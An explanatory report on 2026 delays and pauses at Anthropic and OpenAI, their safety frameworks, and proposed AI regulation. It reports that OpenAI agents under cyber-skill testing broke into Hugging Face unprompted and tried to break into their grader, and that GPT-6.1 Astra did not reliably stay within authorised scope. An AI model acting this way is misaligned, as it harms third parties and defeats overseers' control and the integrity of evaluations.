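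Anthropic held back its Mythos model for much longer. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, the company said in April 2026 that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, dates the wait from February to June and quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

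Anthropic's stated reason was again a dangerous ability, which safety frameworks are meant to catch. By then the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so it chose to delay for about four months without that rule requiring it. The restriction was imperfect, because an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The delay gave competitors a lot of time, which makes commercial interest a weaker explanation, although Anthropic also had an interest in avoiding blame for a wave of cyberattacks.

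#### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They also tried to break into the system grading them, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

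On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

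A model's escape from its test environment best explains OpenAI's pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the two directly, and OpenAI spent the time fixing the weaknesses that the incident had exposed. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. The 2025 framework did not require a pause after an incident of this kind.

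The company also had strong commercial reasons to stop, because a second attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers. The pause was still real, but these reasons may explain why it was short. OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September, a little over a month after announcing the pause. Staff can make up a two-week delay in training by shortening later stages, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed the release, if at all.

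#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Six days after that launch, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributed the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised, and reported that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

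This is the best evidence of staff influence, since OpenAI had planned a release and the researchers gave their warnings before it. But the warnings would have been less persuasive without supporting test results or the attack two months earlier. OpenAI has not publicly tied the decision to a particular threshold, but its framework calls for evidence that a capable model follows instructions, so the researchers had a written standard to cite.

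Government pressure may have played a part too. OpenAI signed the White House accord a day later, and a dangerous launch in the following weeks would have embarrassed everyone involved. But the accord's terms were loose, so this is a weak explanation by itself. OpenAI lost the sales that a better model would have brought, but business customers also have good reason to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions. Safety and product quality overlap much more for a fault like this than for biological weapons, because a model could be excellent for ordinary customers and still help a terrorist make such weapons.

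### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time.

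Anthropic has continued small-scale research during the delay. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access. The company is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and has moved technical staff to this work. If Anthropic is not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

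Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new frontier models until it becomes better at detecting misuse. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, "costly delays".

#### Whether the framework caused it

No threshold appears to have triggered the delay. Anthropic set a higher standard and then decided that it did not yet meet that standard. Under its February policy, Anthropic still promises a delay only when it has a clear lead. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic did not have one. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than its policy required, nine months after weakening it.

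The framework may have helped indirectly. According to Freedom Bunker, the Responsible Scaling Officer now signs off on a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. This would have given staff who thought the security was inadequate a chance to say so before the run began.

Amodei denied that the delay was caused by an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes the delay as proactive. But in September Amodei had said that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building new AI had convinced him the industry must slow down. He added that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. The attack could have changed his general view without being the direct reason for the November decision.

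Pressure from the White House is a poor explanation, since President Trump had dismissed the call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Pressure from Congress may be a better one. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so Anthropic had a reason to show legislators what it considered responsible behaviour. Staff had also called for the industry to slow down, but Amodei agreed with them, so there is no sign that they forced him to act.

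#### Whether outsiders can believe it

Only Anthropic knew the original start date, and it alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. Critics have therefore suggested that Amodei publicly described an ordinary schedule delay as restraint.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus is evidence against that suspicion. Tech Trenches points out that on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company risks legal penalties if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, accepts that Anthropic changed something.

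The prospectus also differs from Amodei's account. In it, Anthropic told investors about the risk of theft, which threatens its property as well as the public, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. A month later, Amodei gave alignment as a second purpose of the work. Anthropic may have widened the work in the meantime, or it may have emphasised what each audience cared about most. Commercial interest probably explains more of the security work than of the alignment work.

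#### What the delay cost

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one large competitor did not slow its releases to match.

However, the model Anthropic delayed would not have gone on sale for some time anyway. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The company could also recover some of the lost time if the smaller experiments it is still running make the eventual training run more efficient. Any lost revenue would come in 2027, and to estimate it, outsiders would have to guess when the model would have been released without the delay.

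thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a fair summary of Anthropic's record: it sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do what he considers right, and sometimes does not. He adds that circumstances occasionally force its choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research if they have found it safe to run internally.

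The wait addresses a weakness in rules about release, which is that a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused about 80% of the increase. Although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, if the estimate is roughly right, a rule that covers only release leaves out one of the most important uses of a new model.

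A pause is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The pause gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps design another.

Heron's researchers would lose little work by waiting 14 days to use a new model. If it would let them work 20% faster than the previous one does, they would lose about 2.8 days' work at the old pace. The loss is larger if each new model is a greater improvement, and it recurs every time the company trains one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, in which they would lose about 12 to 18 days' work on the same assumption.

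No published threshold or known incident required exactly 14 days, so the best explanation is that Anthropic wanted to try out a rule it hoped Congress would adopt. The rule is hard to enforce because a researcher who asks the new model to fix a training method could be doing safety work, capability research or both, and Anthropic decides which. Tech Trenches objects that the company has not promised to keep or publish a log of which projects used the model. Embedded evaluators could check, but thezvi writes that companies have not given them the full access that the phrase "employee-like" suggests.

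### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. If investors had expected the delay to be very expensive, they might have sold. Tech Trenches concluded that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a cost. The rise is weak evidence for this, and even weaker evidence that investors reward caution, because too many other things were happening that could also have moved the price.

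Anthropic's shares were already recovering. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that they had risen about 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before the market opened on 30 November. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed that day's rise to a rebound in AI stocks, after Anthropic lost 26.5% in the four days following its listing.

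Some investors also had to buy Anthropic shares regardless of what they thought of the essay, because funds that track an index must hold the shares in it. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Only a small part of Anthropic's stock trades freely, so these purchases could move the price more than they would at an older company.

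Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs where it could, partly for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. An investor who bought Anthropic shares that afternoon may have been impressed by what Claude could replace and ignored the delay, which the prospectus had already disclosed.

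Large movements were normal for the stock. It traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November and as high as $123.20 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). A better test would compare Anthropic with similar companies over several delays, each announced when there was no other important news.

### Whether delays and regulation serve the leading companies

Leading developers could gain from caution. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release advertises the model's power, and can still sell access to selected customers or use the model in its own research. Strict laws may also suit leading developers better than they suit smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules in its own favour.

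Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued in response to the November essay that large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require and could use the rules to keep competitors out. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about a company that had just raised $81 billion. The post also lists warnings that came close to product launches or share sales, with the caveat that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Leading AI companies launch products and raise money so often that some warnings would fall near such events by chance.

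Amodei's proposals are good evidence against the simplest version of this view, which is that his company mainly wants protection. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they had built very capable models. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations, and he wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas. A mandatory wait of up to 90 days would also use up much of a lead that lasts only a few months.

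An American law would not stop Chinese developers either, and they publish strong models that anyone can download. Freedom Bunker reports that one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. The leading companies also disagree with one another. After the September essay, Mark Zuckerberg said that AI companies should police themselves without a cartel, although Meta could easily afford the lawyers and evaluators that Amodei's rules would require.

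The strongest evidence for self-interest is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the bill's full text became public, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state laws.

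In an essay six weeks later, Amodei called for much stricter rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have thought in October that a weaker bill had a better chance of passing. When Congress considers a bill, the text Anthropic's lobbyists support will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.
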